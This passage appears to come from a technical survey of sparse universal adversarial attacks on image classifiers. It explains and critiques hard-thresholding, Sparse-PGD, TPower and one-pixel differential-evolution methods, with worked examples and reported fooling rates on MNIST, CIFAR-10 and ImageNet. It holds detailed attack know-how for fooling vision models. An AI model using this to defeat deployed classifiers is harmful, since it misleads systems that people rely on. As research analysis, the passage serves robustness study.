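Computing the gradient on every image at every step is slow, so attackers usually estimate it from a small random batch. In a large collection where half of the images have the first gradient and half have the second, a batch of one image always wrongly selects the first pixel. A batch of two does so half the time, when both images have the same gradient. The error rate falls to 12.5% for batches of four and about 0.05% for batches of 16.

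Entries are harder to rank on real images, because many near the cut-off have almost the same average gradient. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so separating two entries whose gradients are half as far apart takes about four times as many images. In a dense attack, later steps can average out the error from one batch, but hard thresholding erases the value built up in any entry that misses the cut.

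de Vazelhes, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Zeroth-Order Hard-Thresholding*, analysed this conflict for gradients estimated from a model's outputs. Each step has to bring the vector close enough to the solution that thresholding cannot throw it further away again. In a test with a simple quadratic function of 5,000 variables, the search moved away from the solution when they estimated each gradient from 1 or 20 random directions. Larger samples help, and so does keeping more entries, although a larger $k$ also makes this kind of gradient estimate less accurate. Their own attacks used a separate perturbation for each image, and on ImageNet they allowed 100,000 of 268,203 values to change, which is hardly sparse.

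Another remedy is to remember earlier gradients. Yuan, de Vazelhes and colleagues (2026), in *New Insight of Variance Reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding*, store a gradient $a_j$ for every image $j$ and, after sampling image $i$, use the estimate

$$g = \nabla \ell_i(v) - a_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j.$$

In the two-image example, if the stored gradients are still accurate, sampling the first image gives $(4,1,3) - (4,1,3) + (0,1,3) = (0,1,3)$, which is the correct average, so a batch of one image selects the correct pixel. Storing the gradients for 10,000 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 6 gigabytes of memory at four bytes per number. Another variant stores only one average gradient and recomputes the rest. Yuan and colleagues say that reducing the noise eases the conflict but doesn't remove it, and their proofs assume a form of convexity that neural networks generally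 lack.

### A full support changes only by swaps

While the perturbation has fewer than $k$ nonzero entries, the attacker can add a pixel without removing another. Once it has $k$, a new pixel can enter only if a single step makes its entry larger in magnitude than an existing nonzero entry, which is then set to zero.

Suppose $k=1$ and the perturbation changes one pixel by 30 levels. Another pixel has a gradient of 5, and the step size is 1. The step raises the second pixel to 5, but thresholding sets it back to zero, so the next step starts from zero. Unless the first pixel's entry shrinks, the second pixel will never replace the first. A step size above 6 would allow the swap but might overshoot the best value for a pixel already in use.

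L-stationarity describes the points at which such a search can stop. For a number $L>0$, a perturbation $v^*$ is L-stationary if

$$v^* \in H_k\Big(v^* + \frac{1}{L}\nabla F(v^*)\Big),$$

which means that a step of size $1/L$ followed by thresholding can return the same vector. (The symbol $\in$ allows for ties.) Two conditions together are equivalent to this definition. The gradient has to be zero at every nonzero entry of $v^*$, and at every other entry its magnitude must be at most $L\,M_k(v^*)$, where $M_k$ is the $k$-th largest magnitude in the perturbation. If fewer than $k$ entries are nonzero, then $M_k = 0$ and the whole gradient has to vanish.

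Bergamaschi and colleagues illustrate the definition with the vector (0, 1) and $k=1$. The gradient of the loss to be maximised is (4, 0), so the second entry, the only one in use, cannot be improved, but increasing the first would raise the loss. With $L=2$, the step leads to (2, 1), and thresholding keeps the first entry instead of the second. With $L=8$, it leads to (0.5, 1), and thresholding restores the original vector. The point is L-stationary only for $L$ of 4 or more, so smaller values of $L$ make the condition stricter. Every optimal solution is L-stationary for all $L$ above the largest rate at which the gradient can change, but so are many points that are not optimal.

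### Probabilistic iterative hard thresholding

Bergamaschi and colleagues designed a version of the algorithm that uses gradients estimated from random batches. It starts with a sparse vector and a clipping level $\tau$, which limits the length of each step.

1. Sample a batch and compute the gradient estimate $g$.
2. Move by $\alpha g$, shortening the step to length $\tau$ if it is longer.
3. Sort the entries of the result, take the positions of the $k$ largest as the estimated support $I$, and set all the others to zero.
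4. Estimate the average loss before and after the step from samples.
5. Accept the step if the estimated gain is at least $\eta_1 \tau \|g_I\|_2$ and $\|g_I\|_2 \ge \eta_2 \tau$, where $g_I$ is the part of the gradient on the estimated support. Otherwise keep the old perturbation.
6. After an accepted step, multiply $\tau$ by a factor $\gamma$, up to a fixed maximum. After a rejected one, divide it by $\gamma$.

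In the experiments, $\tau$ started at 1 with a maximum of 10, $\gamma$ was 2, and both $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ were 0.0001. With such a low threshold, almost any measured improvement passes the test. The test can detect a bad choice of pixels only if the loss is estimated on more images than the gradient was. In the two-image example, a batch containing only the first image would select the first pixel, and measuring the loss on that same image would make this choice look correct.

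*Probabilistic Iterative Hard Thresholding for Sparse Learning*, a 2024 preprint by Bergamaschi, Cristofari and colleagues, tried to stabilise the support with a moving average. It gave each complete ordering of the entries a weight, raised that weight each time the ordering recurred, and used the ordering with the largest weight. But with hundreds of entries, a complete ordering would almost never recur, so the method would nearly always use the newest one. The formulas in the journal version use only the current ordering.

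### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that, with sufficiently high probability, the error in the gradient estimate is at most proportional to $\tau$ and the error in the loss estimate is at most proportional to $\tau^2$. Since sampling errors fall with the square root of the sample size, halving $\tau$ takes about four times as many images for the gradient and 16 times as many for the loss.

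Under these and some smoothness assumptions, the clipping level and the gradient on the estimated support both tend to zero with probability one. Every limit point of the search is $L$-stationary for *some* $L > 0$.

This is a weak guarantee because the theorem puts no upper limit on $L$. If a perturbation uses all $k$ places and its gradient is zero there, it satisfies the definition for any large enough $L$. With $L = 4{,}000$, for example, the vector (0, 1) qualifies even if the gradient is (4,000, 0). The theorem therefore does not rule out an unused pixel that would work far better than the selected ones. This matters in practice because the clipping level $\tau$ shrinks, and a new entry can never be larger than $\tau$. Once $\tau$ is well below the smallest entry in use, no further swap can happen.

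The theorem also does not guarantee the best support or any particular fooling rate. A 28 by 28 image has about $10^{47}$ possible supports of 25 pixels, and the search could in principle end at any that contains a suitable stationary point.

The experiments also fall outside the theorem's conditions. Two inequalities in the proof together require $\eta_2$ to exceed $3\sqrt{k}/\tau_{\max}$, where $\tau_{\max}$ is the maximum clipping level. With $k = 25$ pixels and $\tau_{\max} = 10$, $\eta_2$ must exceed 1.5, but Bergamaschi and colleagues used 0.0001. One accuracy condition also looks too strong as printed. It requires the error of the linear approximation to shrink with the cube of $\tau$, but for a curved function that error shrinks only with the square.

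### A universal attack on handwritten digits

Bergamaschi and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. They fitted one perturbation to the entire set of 60,000 images. For an image $x$ and a target digit $t$, they minimised

$$\|v\|_2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{j\neq t} p_j(x+v) - p_t(x+v),\; 0\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to digit $j$ and $c$ is a weight. The second term becomes zero once the target digit leads, so the attack gains nothing by pushing an already fooled image further. In the untargeted version, they chose the easiest wrong digit for each image.

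They also required every pixel of $x+v$ to stay between 0 and 1, but didn't explain how they applied this limit to a shared perturbation. Taken literally, the limit would forbid any change to a pixel that is black in one image and white in another, so they presumably clipped each perturbed image.

As the pixel budget rose, accuracy fell and the classifier assigned the target digit to more images. The paper's printed examples show successful attacks targeting the digit 5 with 25 changed pixels, or 3.2% of the image. The targeted attack was stronger than the untargeted one, although an untargeted attack has more ways to succeed. Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute this to the form of the loss. Cancellation between images probably contributes too, because the untargeted attack may have to push different images towards different digits, while the targeted attack pushes them all towards one.

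Bergamaschi and colleagues report the accuracies only as curves. They do not name the classifier architecture, mention separate test images, or compare the algorithm with any other attack. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a few shared pixels can substantially reduce accuracy on these digits, but it cannot show whether this algorithm chooses pixels better than a simpler method would.

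Results on MNIST are also weak evidence about photographs. MNIST digits are centred, similar in size and drawn on a plain background, so a given position near the edge is black in almost every image, and a fixed bright pixel there has its full effect nearly every time. Photographs lack this regularity, so clipping can remove much more of the change. A 224 by 224 colour photograph also has 192 times as many values to rank as a digit, and the same 3.2% share would be about 1,600 pixels.

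### A small test on colour photographs

Yuan and colleagues applied hard thresholding to a universal attack on only ten aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10. They allowed 60 colour values to change, spread over 20 to 60 pixels. They estimated gradients from the classifier's log-probabilities and stopped each method once it had used more than 600 loss evaluations.

Yuan and colleagues state that their most successful method fooled seven of the ten images, but the labels in their table show six. A lower average loss did not reliably mean more fooled images. In the table, the method that reached the lowest training loss fooled only four, while the earlier algorithm of de Vazelhes and colleagues fooled five. Three images received a wrong label under all five methods. The table gives no predictions for the clean images, so these three may have been easy targets, or the classifier may have mislabeled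 them even without the perturbation.

The test used the same ten images to fit the perturbation and to score it. The images all belong to one class, so the test also avoids much of the difficulty of finding a perturbation that works across classes. It shows that the method can run on colour images, but it is weak evidence of the fooling rate on new images.

### Optimising positions and values separately

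Hard thresholding uses one number per entry for two purposes. The size of the entry is both the change to the image and the score that decides whether the position stays in the support. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, separate the two in an image-specific attack called Sparse-PGD. They write the perturbation as

$$v = p \odot m,$$

where $p$ holds a proposed change for every pixel, $m$ is a mask with a 1 at up to $k$ pixels and a 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The budget counts pixels, not colour values.

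An attacker cannot follow a gradient through a mask of zeros and ones, so each pixel also has a continuous score $s_i$. In every round, the attack

- sets the mask to 1 at the $k$ pixels with the highest scores,
- moves the proposed changes $p$ by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, clipping them so that pixel values stay legal, and
- moves the scores in the direction that should raise the loss, ignoring the jump from scores to mask when it computes this gradient.

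If gradient steps keep raising an unused pixel's score, it can eventually exceed the score of a selected pixel, even if this takes many rounds. Iterative hard thresholding would instead reset the unused pixel to zero each round.

The proposed changes need a similar adjustment because their exact gradient is zero wherever the mask is zero, which would leave unused pixels with outdated values. Zhong and colleagues also run a version that replaces the mask in this gradient with $\sigma(s_i)$, a smooth function of the score with values between 0 and 1. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel can then move by the full step, even if the mask excludes it. They found that the two versions complement each other, with the exact gradient better at refining the current support and the modified one better at exploring others.

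The mask can still get stuck, because small changes in the scores often leave the top $k$ unchanged. If the mask stays the same for three rounds and the attack has not succeeded, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores. Zhong and colleagues report that simply projecting after each gradient step, as Croce and Hein did in their L0 version of projected gradient descent, is very likely to end in a local maximum. They found their attack fast enough to use during training.

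Sparse-PGD computes a new perturbation for each image, and neither Bergamaschi and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues use it in their universal attacks. Adapting it looks straightforward. The attacker would average the gradients for $p$ and $s$ over a batch, clip each perturbed image separately, and use the fooling rate on a set of images to decide when to stop or draw new scores. Small batches would still add noise to the scores, but each score would combine gradients from many rounds, which might make the choice of pixels more stable than ranking them from a single step.

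## Choosing pixels by their effect on a hidden layer

Gradient ascent on the loss selects pixels by their effect on the classifier's final output. An attacker can instead look for pixels that disturb a hidden layer, a stage of computation between the image and the class scores, and hope that the disturbance carries through the later layers and changes the label. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used this idea to build a dense universal attack in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*. Kuvshinova and colleagues later added a limit on the number of changed pixels. Both attacks need white-box access and a small batch of photographs, but no labels.

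### The Jacobian of a layer

Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers that a chosen layer outputs for the image $x$. The layer's Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of rates of change, with one row for each of those numbers and one column for each colour value in the image. For a small perturbation $v$,

$$h(x+v) - h(x) \approx J(x)\,v.$$

Consider images with three greyscale pixels and a layer with two outputs. Suppose two such images have the Jacobians

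$$J(x_1) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(x_2) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In image 1, raising pixel 1 by one unit raises the layer's first output by 3 and does not affect the other. In image 2, raising pixel 1 affects neither output. The tables differ because the network is not linear, so a pixel's effect depends on the rest of the image.

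The attack compares perturbations by the size of the displacement $b = J(x)v$ they cause in the layer, measured by the norm $\|b\|_q = (\sum_a |b_a|^q)^{1/q}$. With $q=1$, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and larger values of $q$ give more weight to the largest changes.

### The dense method

Khrulkov and Oseledets look for the perturbation that displaces the layer most over a whole batch of images:

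$$\max_v \sum_{j} \|J(x_j)\,v\|_q^q \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|v\|_p = 1.$$

Stacking the Jacobians of all the images gives one tall matrix $J$, and the sum becomes $\|Jv\|_q^q$. A solution is a $(p,q)$-singular vector of $J$, which for $p=q=2$ is the ordinary leading singular vector. The attacker computes this vector once and multiplies it by the desired amplitude.

The objective ignores the direction of the displacement. If a pixel raises a layer output in one photograph and lowers it in another, both changes count in full, whereas opposite effects on the loss would cancel. However, a large displacement may not change the label.

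The matrix is too large to store. For the first pooling layer of VGG-19 and a batch of 64 images, it has about 7.7 trillion entries and would take roughly 30 terabytes. The search needs only the products $Jv$ and $J^\top y$, which deep learning software can compute without building the matrix. The product $J^\top y$ is the gradient of the weighted sum $y^\top h(x)$, so an ordinary backward pass computes it. Differentiating $v^\top J^\top y$ with respect to $y$ then gives $Jv$.

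With these two products, the attacker can run a generalised power method. Define $\psi_r(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,|z|^{r-1}$, applied to each entry separately, and let $p^*$ satisfy $1/p + 1/p^* = 1$. Each round replaces $v$ with

$$\psi_{p^*}\big(J^\top \psi_q(Jv)\big)$$

and rescales the result to unit norm. For $p=q=2$, the function $\psi_2$ changes nothing, so each round multiplies $v$ by $J^\top J$. This stretches the part of $v$ that lies along the leading singular vector more than any other part, until that part dominates.

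Khrulkov and Oseledets set $p=\infty$, $q=10$ and an amplitude of 10 levels, and fitted their perturbations to 64 images. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, their best perturbations had fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50. When they used only 16 images, the fooling rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. They estimated that fitting a perturbation to 32 images would take one minute on a graphics card of the time and give a fooling rate of about 60%. On the same hardware, the original 2016 algorithm took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached roughly 20%.

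The attack may need so few images because each one supplies a lot of information. The Jacobian of VGG-19's first pooling layer has 802,816 rows per image, while a loss gradient has one. Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, use no images. They compute the leading singular vector of each linear layer's weight matrix and fit one dense perturbation so that its effect on each of these layers aligns with that layer's vector. They report that the attack success rate falls by only 4% when the attacker can read just half of the linear layers.

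The size of the displacement does not reliably predict the fooling rate. On VGG-16, a perturbation that displaced one layer by 6,283 per unit of amplitude fooled the network on 50% of images, while another that displaced an earlier layer by 1,166 fooled it on 52%. The layers differ in scale and number of outputs, so their displacements are not directly comparable. An attacker therefore has to try several layers and measure the fooling rate for each.

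### Adding a limit on the number of pixels

The dense method already has a setting that produces sparse perturbations. With $p=1$, the largest displacement always comes from a perturbation that puts its whole budget into one colour value. This is too sparse to be useful in practice, and values of $p$ above 1 give no control over the number of nonzero entries. Kuvshinova and colleagues therefore add an explicit limit:

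$$\max_v \|Jv\|_q^q \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|v\|_p = 1, \quad \|v\|_0 \le k.$$

To solve it, they introduce a second vector $y$, the dual variable, with one weight for each row of $J$. Any norm is equal to the largest weighted sum that suitably limited weights can produce:

$$\|b\|_q = \max_{\|y\|_{q^*}=1} y^\top b, \qquad \frac{1}{q}+\frac{1}{q^*}=1.$$

Maximising a norm and maximising its $q$-th power give the same solution, so the problem becomes

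$$\max_{v}\;\max_{y}\; y^\top J v,$$

with the limits on $v$ as before and $\|y\|_{q^*}=1$. This expression is linear in $y$ when $v$ is fixed, and linear in $v$ when $y$ is fixed. The attacker can therefore alternate between two easy problems.

**With $v$ fixed**, let $b = Jv$. The best weights are

$$y = \frac{\psi_q(b)}{\|\psi_q(b)\|_{q^*}}.$$

Substituting these weights into $y^\top b$ gives $\|b\|_q$, the largest possible value. For $q=1$, the weights are the signs of the entries of $b$.

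**With $y$ fixed**, let $d = J^\top y$. The entry $d_i$ is the increase in the weighted layer output per unit of change in colour value $i$, and the attacker has to maximise $d^\top v$. If the support $S$ were already known, the best values on it would be proportional to $\psi_{p^*}(d_i)$, and the maximum would be

$$\Big(\sum_{i \in S} |d_i|^{p^*}\Big)^{1/p^*}.$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the best support consists of the $k$ entries with the largest $|d_i|$. Hard thresholding therefore solves this half of the problem exactly.

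Combining the two steps gives the update

$$d_t = \sum_j J(x_j)^\top \psi_q\big(J(x_j)\,v_t\big), \qquad v_{t+1} = \frac{\psi_{p^*}\big(H_k(d_t)\big)}{\big\|\psi_{p^*}\big(H_k(d_t)\big)\big\|_p},$$

where $H_k$ is hard thresholding. The update omits the scaling of $y$, which does not affect the ranking of the entries. As long as $k$ stays the same, the displacement can never fall from one round to the next, because each step solves its own problem exactly.

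Kuvshinova and colleagues call the attack TPower, after the truncated power method from Yuan and Zhang's *Truncated Power Method for Sparse Eigenvalue Problems* (2011). That method handles the case $p=q=2$ and is used in statistics, for example to find a few variables that account for much of the variation in a dataset.

### Full amplitude at every selected position

All the TPower experiments use $p=\infty$, for which $p^*=1$ and $\psi_1(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)$, so the update sets each of the $k$ selected entries to $+1$ or $-1$ and all others to zero. It does this because $d^\top v$, like the linear score that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, is largest when every selected entry moves as far as the limit allows. For example, with $k=2$ and $d = (5, -0.1, 0.02)$, the perturbation is $(1, -1, 0)$. The second entry moves as far as the first, even though its effect is only a fiftieth as large.

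The attacker therefore chooses only positions and signs, and multiplies the result by the amplitude bound at the end. In iterative hard thresholding, a pixel that has built up a large change is hard to displace. TPower instead ranks pixels by $d$, which it recomputes every round, so an unused pixel can enter the perturbation in one step. Pixels already in use still have an advantage, because $d$ depends on how the current perturbation moves the layer.

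The method relies on two assumptions that become doubtful at the full amplitude of 255 levels. First, it assumes that changes are small enough for the Jacobian to describe the response. Khrulkov and Oseledets justified this by noting that adversarial perturbations are usually small. Second, the search ignores clipping. Kuvshinova and colleagues clip the perturbed test images, so their perturbations replace the selected colour values with 0 or 255 instead of adding to them. The linear approximation therefore cannot be used to determine whether the chosen pixels still work, and the fooling rates are needed to check this.

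### A worked example

For the same two small images, with $p=\infty$, $q=1$ and $k=1$, changing one pixel by one unit displaces the layer by the sum of the absolute values in that pixel's column.

| Changed pixel | Displacement in image 1 | Displacement in image 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pixel 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pixel 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

An attacker who fitted the perturbation to image 1 alone would select pixel 1. With both images, pixel 3 is the best choice.

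Suppose the search starts from $v = (1,1,1)$. The stacked displacement is $Jv = (4,2,2,3)$, so all four weights in $y$ are 1. Summing the rows of both Jacobians gives $d = (3,2,6)$, and thresholding keeps pixel 3. The next round gives the same $d$, so the search has converged on the best perturbation.

If the search starts from pixel 1, with $v = (1,0,0)$, the displacement is $(3,0,0,0)$. The update then gives weight only to the first row, so $d = (3,0,1)$ and thresholding keeps pixel 1. The search stays at pixel 1 permanently, although pixel 3 would displace the layer twice as far, because most of pixel 3's effect is on the other three rows, which get no weight.

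### Reducing the pixel budget in stages

Starting with every pixel in use does not always prevent this. From $v = (1, 1, -0.4)$, the displacement is $(2.6, 0.6, -0.8, 0.2)$, the weights are $(1,1,-1,1)$, and $d = (3,2,2)$. An attacker who cuts the perturbation to one pixel at this point keeps pixel 1 and gets stuck. Keeping all three pixels for one more round changes the perturbation to $(1,1,1)$, and the search then finds pixel 3.

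TPower follows the same strategy on a larger scale. It starts from random values with a large $k$ and reduces $k$ in stages to the target. For example, reducing $k$ from 150,528, the number of colour values in a 224 by 224 image, to 2,509 in ten equal proportional cuts would remove about a third of the remaining entries each time.

The published pseudocode would not quite do this, because it recomputes the size of each cut from the current $k$, so the cuts become smaller as $k$ approaches the target. With ten cuts, the search would end with more than 10,000 entries instead of 2,509. Kuvshinova and colleagues presumably fixed the proportion at the start in their program, since the values of $k$ in their results match the target.

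Yuan and Zhang proposed this strategy of running the method with a large $k$ and using the result as the starting point for a smaller $k$. They also suggested starting from the single entry with the largest diagonal value in the matrix. In the attack with $p=q=2$, this is the colour value that displaces the layer most on its own. Finding it directly would take 150,528 Jacobian products for each image, so a random start requires much less computation.

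### When the search can find the right pixels

Kuvshinova and colleagues acknowledge that the truncated power method has a narrow convergence region, which means that the theory guarantees a good result only from starting points that are already close to it. Yuan and Zhang assume that the matrix is a noisy version of one whose leading eigenvector has only $\bar{k}$ nonzero entries. Their guarantee requires the overlap between that eigenvector and the starting vector (the absolute value of their inner product) to exceed a constant times

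$$\rho + \sqrt{\bar{k}/k},$$

where $\rho$ measures the noise on small sets of entries. A larger $k$ reduces the second term and makes a poor starting point acceptable, but it also lets in more noise. This is why Yuan and Zhang suggest using a large $k$ early on and a smaller one later.

Hajłasz, Musco and colleagues (2026), in *Dimension-independent eigenvalue approximation for sparse matrices*, removed the assumption of an underlying matrix with an exactly sparse eigenvector. Let $g$ be the relative gap between the two largest eigenvalues in magnitude, $a$ the starting overlap, and $r$ the number of entries needed to approximate the leading eigenvector closely. Their guarantee requires the method to keep at least

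$$\frac{10\,r}{g^2 a^2}$$

entries. Even with $g = 0.5$ and $a^2 = 0.5$, this means keeping 80 times as many entries as the approximation needs. A budget of 2,509 would be enough only if 31 entries could describe the eigenvector accurately. A random start is much worse, because its squared overlap in 150,528 dimensions averages 1/150,528, and the required number of entries would exceed the size of the image.

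The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for TPower as Kuvshinova and colleagues ran it. It also covers only $p=q=2$, and it describes how closely the method approaches the unrestricted leading eigenvector, whereas an attacker wants the best perturbation with $k$ nonzero entries. That perturbation may be useful even if the unrestricted solution is spread over the whole image.

### Selecting small squares

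TPower can also select square blocks of pixels. The attacker divides the image into a grid of squares, scores each square by the $p^*$-norm of its entries in $d$, and keeps the $k$ squares with the highest scores. With $p=\infty$, the score is the sum of the entries' absolute values. A 4 by 4 square whose 16 entries all equal 1 scores 16, so it ranks above a square with one entry of 10 and 15 zeros. All 16 entries of a selected square change by the full amplitude.

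In this block-sparse version, $k$ is the number of squares. A 224 by 224 image contains 3,136 squares of 4 by 4 pixels, so a budget of 5% allows 157 squares, or 2,512 pixels. With 8 by 8 squares, the same budget allows 39. Larger squares leave fewer supports to choose from, but the attacker must also use weak pixels that lie next to strong ones.

### The ImageNet experiment

Kuvshinova and colleagues divided the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into three sets. They fitted perturbations to 256 randomly chosen images, used 5,000 others to select the best settings, and measured the final results on the remaining 44,744. They describe 256 images as sufficient, which is true of the fitting, but their attacker also had another 5,000 unlabelled images for comparing settings.

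For each network, the search included six values of $q$ from 1 to 10, squares of 1, 4 and 8 pixels a side, and a range of layers. The squares always covered 5% of the pixel positions in total. The search took 765 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 cards for nine models, or 85 per model. Most of the attack's computing time therefore goes to finding good settings, which depend on the network.

The best setting for every model had $q=1$. The table also gives results for the dense method, for which Kuvshinova and colleagues searched separately for the best layer and $q$. They limited the dense perturbations to 10 levels but let the sparse ones use the full range, so the difference between the two columns does not measure the effect of sparsity alone.

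| Model | Side of square, pixels | Squares, $k$ | Fooling rate | Attack success rate | Fooling rate, dense method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet152 | 4 | 157 | 94.84% | 94.24% | 35.93% |
| ResNet101 | 4 | 157 | 94.57% | 93.80% | 50.05% |
| WideResNet101 | 4 | 157 | 94.36% | 93.71% | 36.35% |
| DenseNet161 | 1 | 2,509 | 89.11% | 87.61% | 34.25% |
| InceptionV3 | 1 | 4,471 | 85.04% | 82.83% | 27.88% |
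| ViT | 1 | 2,509 | 52.50% | 46.76% | 26.01% |
| DeiT | 1 | 2,509 | 43.37% | 36.12% | 31.10% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 1 | 2,509 | 37.09% | 29.66% | 34.44% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 1 | 4,500 | 15.22% | 9.66% | 13.49% |

InceptionV3 and EfficientNetB3 have larger values of $k$ because they take larger images. Kuvshinova and colleagues also list VGG-19 among their models, but it appears only in their figures.

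The results vary widely between architectures. The attack changed the predictions of five convolutional networks on at least 85% of the images, but those of EfficientNetB3, which is also convolutional, on only 15%. ViT and DeiT, which are transformers and process an image as a sequence of patches, fall between these extremes. Kuvshinova and colleagues suggest that design choices in the EfficientNets restrict the flow of gradients and so make the attack harder to compute, but they did not test this. If they are right, the low rates could partly reflect a failure to find effective perturbations, and a method that does not use gradients might do better.

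The attack success rate is lower than the fooling rate for every model, and the gap is largest for the more resistant ones. On EfficientNetB3, fewer than one in ten correctly classified images became misclassified. Label changes must have been more common among images that the network already got wrong.

Kuvshinova and colleagues also ran stochastic gradient ascent on the layer's actual displacement instead of its linear approximation, $Jv$. This attack had a lower fooling rate than the linearised method on eight of the nine models, all except ViT. The approximation therefore does not seem to seriously limit the dense method at 10 levels, although the comparison is uneven because the gradient attack used the layers that had worked best for TPower.

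### How the settings affect the result

Khrulkov and Oseledets found that the fooling rate on VGG-19 rose with the exponent $q$ and peaked at around $q = 5$. With TPower, the fooling rate fell as $q$ increased, even on VGG-19. The best $q$ for the dense method varied between 1 and 5, depending on the model.

The worked example suggests a reason. With $q=3$, pixel 1 contributes $3^3 = 27$ to the objective and pixel 3 contributes $1+1+8+8 = 18$, so the attack would select pixel 1, which has no effect on image 2. A high $q$ gives one strong response in one image more weight than moderate responses in many, but a universal perturbation has to affect many images. This should matter less for a dense attack, which changes every pixel and chooses only the signs.

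Targeting earlier layers generally gave higher fooling rates, as Khrulkov and Oseledets had also found. The best layer was the first encoder layer for both transformers and the seventh of 33 residual blocks for ResNet101. Kuvshinova and colleagues take this as support for the idea that a disturbance grows as it passes through the network. The linear approximation may also be more accurate for early layers, because fewer nonlinear operations lie between them and the image.

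To compare square sizes, Kuvshinova and colleagues kept each model's other settings at their best values.

| Model | 1 by 1 | 4 by 4 | 8 by 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet152 | 89.53% | 94.84% | 76.78% |
| DenseNet161 | 89.11% | 78.52% | 64.82% |
| InceptionV3 | 85.04% | 22.36% | 77.66% |
| ViT | 52.50% | 15.44% | 14.54% |
| DeiT | 43.37% | 22.37% | 15.59% |

The attack worked slightly better with 4 by 4 squares on the three ResNets and best with single pixels on the other models. Both transformers resisted larger squares much better. The InceptionV3 result is odd because the fooling rate collapses at 4 by 4 and recovers at 8 by 8. A possible cause is that the search sometimes ends in a poor solution, as it does in the worked example when it starts from pixel 1. The tables don't report the spread across runs from different random starting points, so they don't show how common such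 failures are.

Kuvshinova and colleagues also reduced $k$ by hand to find how few pixels the sparse attack needs to match the fooling rate of the dense method. It needed 0.27% of the pixels on ResNet152 (about 135 in a 224 by 224 image), 0.37% on ResNet101, 0.5% on DenseNet161 and 0.56% on InceptionV3. The dense method's fooling rates on these models were modest, at 28% to 50%, and all four models are among those most vulnerable to the sparse attack. Matching the dense method on EfficientNetB3 would probably take far more pixels, since the sparse attack beat it by less than two percentage points even with 5% of them.

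The attacker has to fix $k$ before the search begins, which Kuvshinova and colleagues list as a limitation. They describe gradually reducing $k$ as a heuristic they needed because the search did not converge well without it. They planned to replace it with an adaptive threshold that would set small entries to zero without fixing the number of pixels in advance.

### The journal version

Kuvshinova and colleagues published a revised version of the work in *Computational Mathematics and Mathematical Physics* in 2025. In the abstract, they still report fitting perturbations to 256 images, but they put more emphasis on transfer between architectures. They now say that changing less than 1% of the pixels gives results comparable to dense attacks, and that changing 5% gives an average fooling rate above 50%. Both statements agree with the preprint, where four models needed less than 1% and the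 average fooling rate over the nine models was 67.3%. The abstract gives no figures for individual models, so the preprint remains the source for those.

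## Searching for pixels without gradients

A black-box attacker can estimate gradients from the model's outputs, as de Vazelhes and colleagues did, or generate complete perturbations, test them on the model and build new ones from those that work best. The second approach suits a pixel limit because each perturbation can change the right number of pixels from the start, so the search needs no thresholding.

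### The one-pixel attack

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched each image separately for a single pixel they could alter to change a classifier's answer. They described each candidate with five numbers for the pixel's column, row, and red, green and blue values. Even a 32 by 32 image allows about 17 billion combinations of position and 8-bit colour, too many to test one by one.

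They searched with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones out of the differences between them:

1. Create 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
2. For each one, pick three candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$ at random and combine them into a new candidate, $a + F(b-c)$, with $F = 0.5$.
3. Apply the new candidate to the image and read the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class.
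4. If this probability is higher than the old candidate's, replace the old candidate with the new one.
5. Repeat for up to 100 generations, but stop once the target class has a probability above 50%.

The difference $b-c$ sets the step size. Early candidates are far apart, so new ones land all over the image. Once the population has gathered around a few good pixels, the differences are small and the search becomes local. Su and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign between $b$ and $c$. This is presumably a misprint, because adding them would double the average coordinate in every generation and soon push the positions outside the image.

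On CIFAR-10, the attack changed the labels of 22.6% to 35.2% of correctly classified images, depending on the network. Su and colleagues also report rates of 63.5% to 72.9%, but on a version of the dataset that includes blurred, rotated and damaged images, and counting images that the network already got wrong. On ImageNet, where they lowered the probability of the true class instead of raising that of a target class, the attack fooled AlexNet on 16% of 150 images. It took an average of 25,600 evaluations per image and changed each colour channel of the pixel by an average of 158 levels, more than half the full range.

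Choosing the pixel and colour at random also worked surprisingly often. On the damaged CIFAR-10 images, random search succeeded on 49.7% for one network, compared with 68.7% for differential evolution. For VGG16, it succeeded on only 15.6%, compared with 63.5%. Su and colleagues state that random search made 100 attempts per image, but also that the two methods used 80,000 evaluations each, so the true advantage of differential evolution is unclear.

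In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, which covers 32 studies from 2017 to 2026, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) report that differential evolution has remained the dominant method for one-pixel attacks. They also criticise the field for relying on toy benchmarks and measuring success inconsistently.

### DEceit, a universal version

Ghosh and colleagues adapted differential evolution to universal perturbations in an algorithm called DEceit. A candidate consists of five numbers for each of $k$ pixels, two for the position and three for the amounts to add to the colour values. Perturbing ten pixels therefore takes 50 numbers, while perturbing every pixel in a 224 by 224 image takes 250,880.

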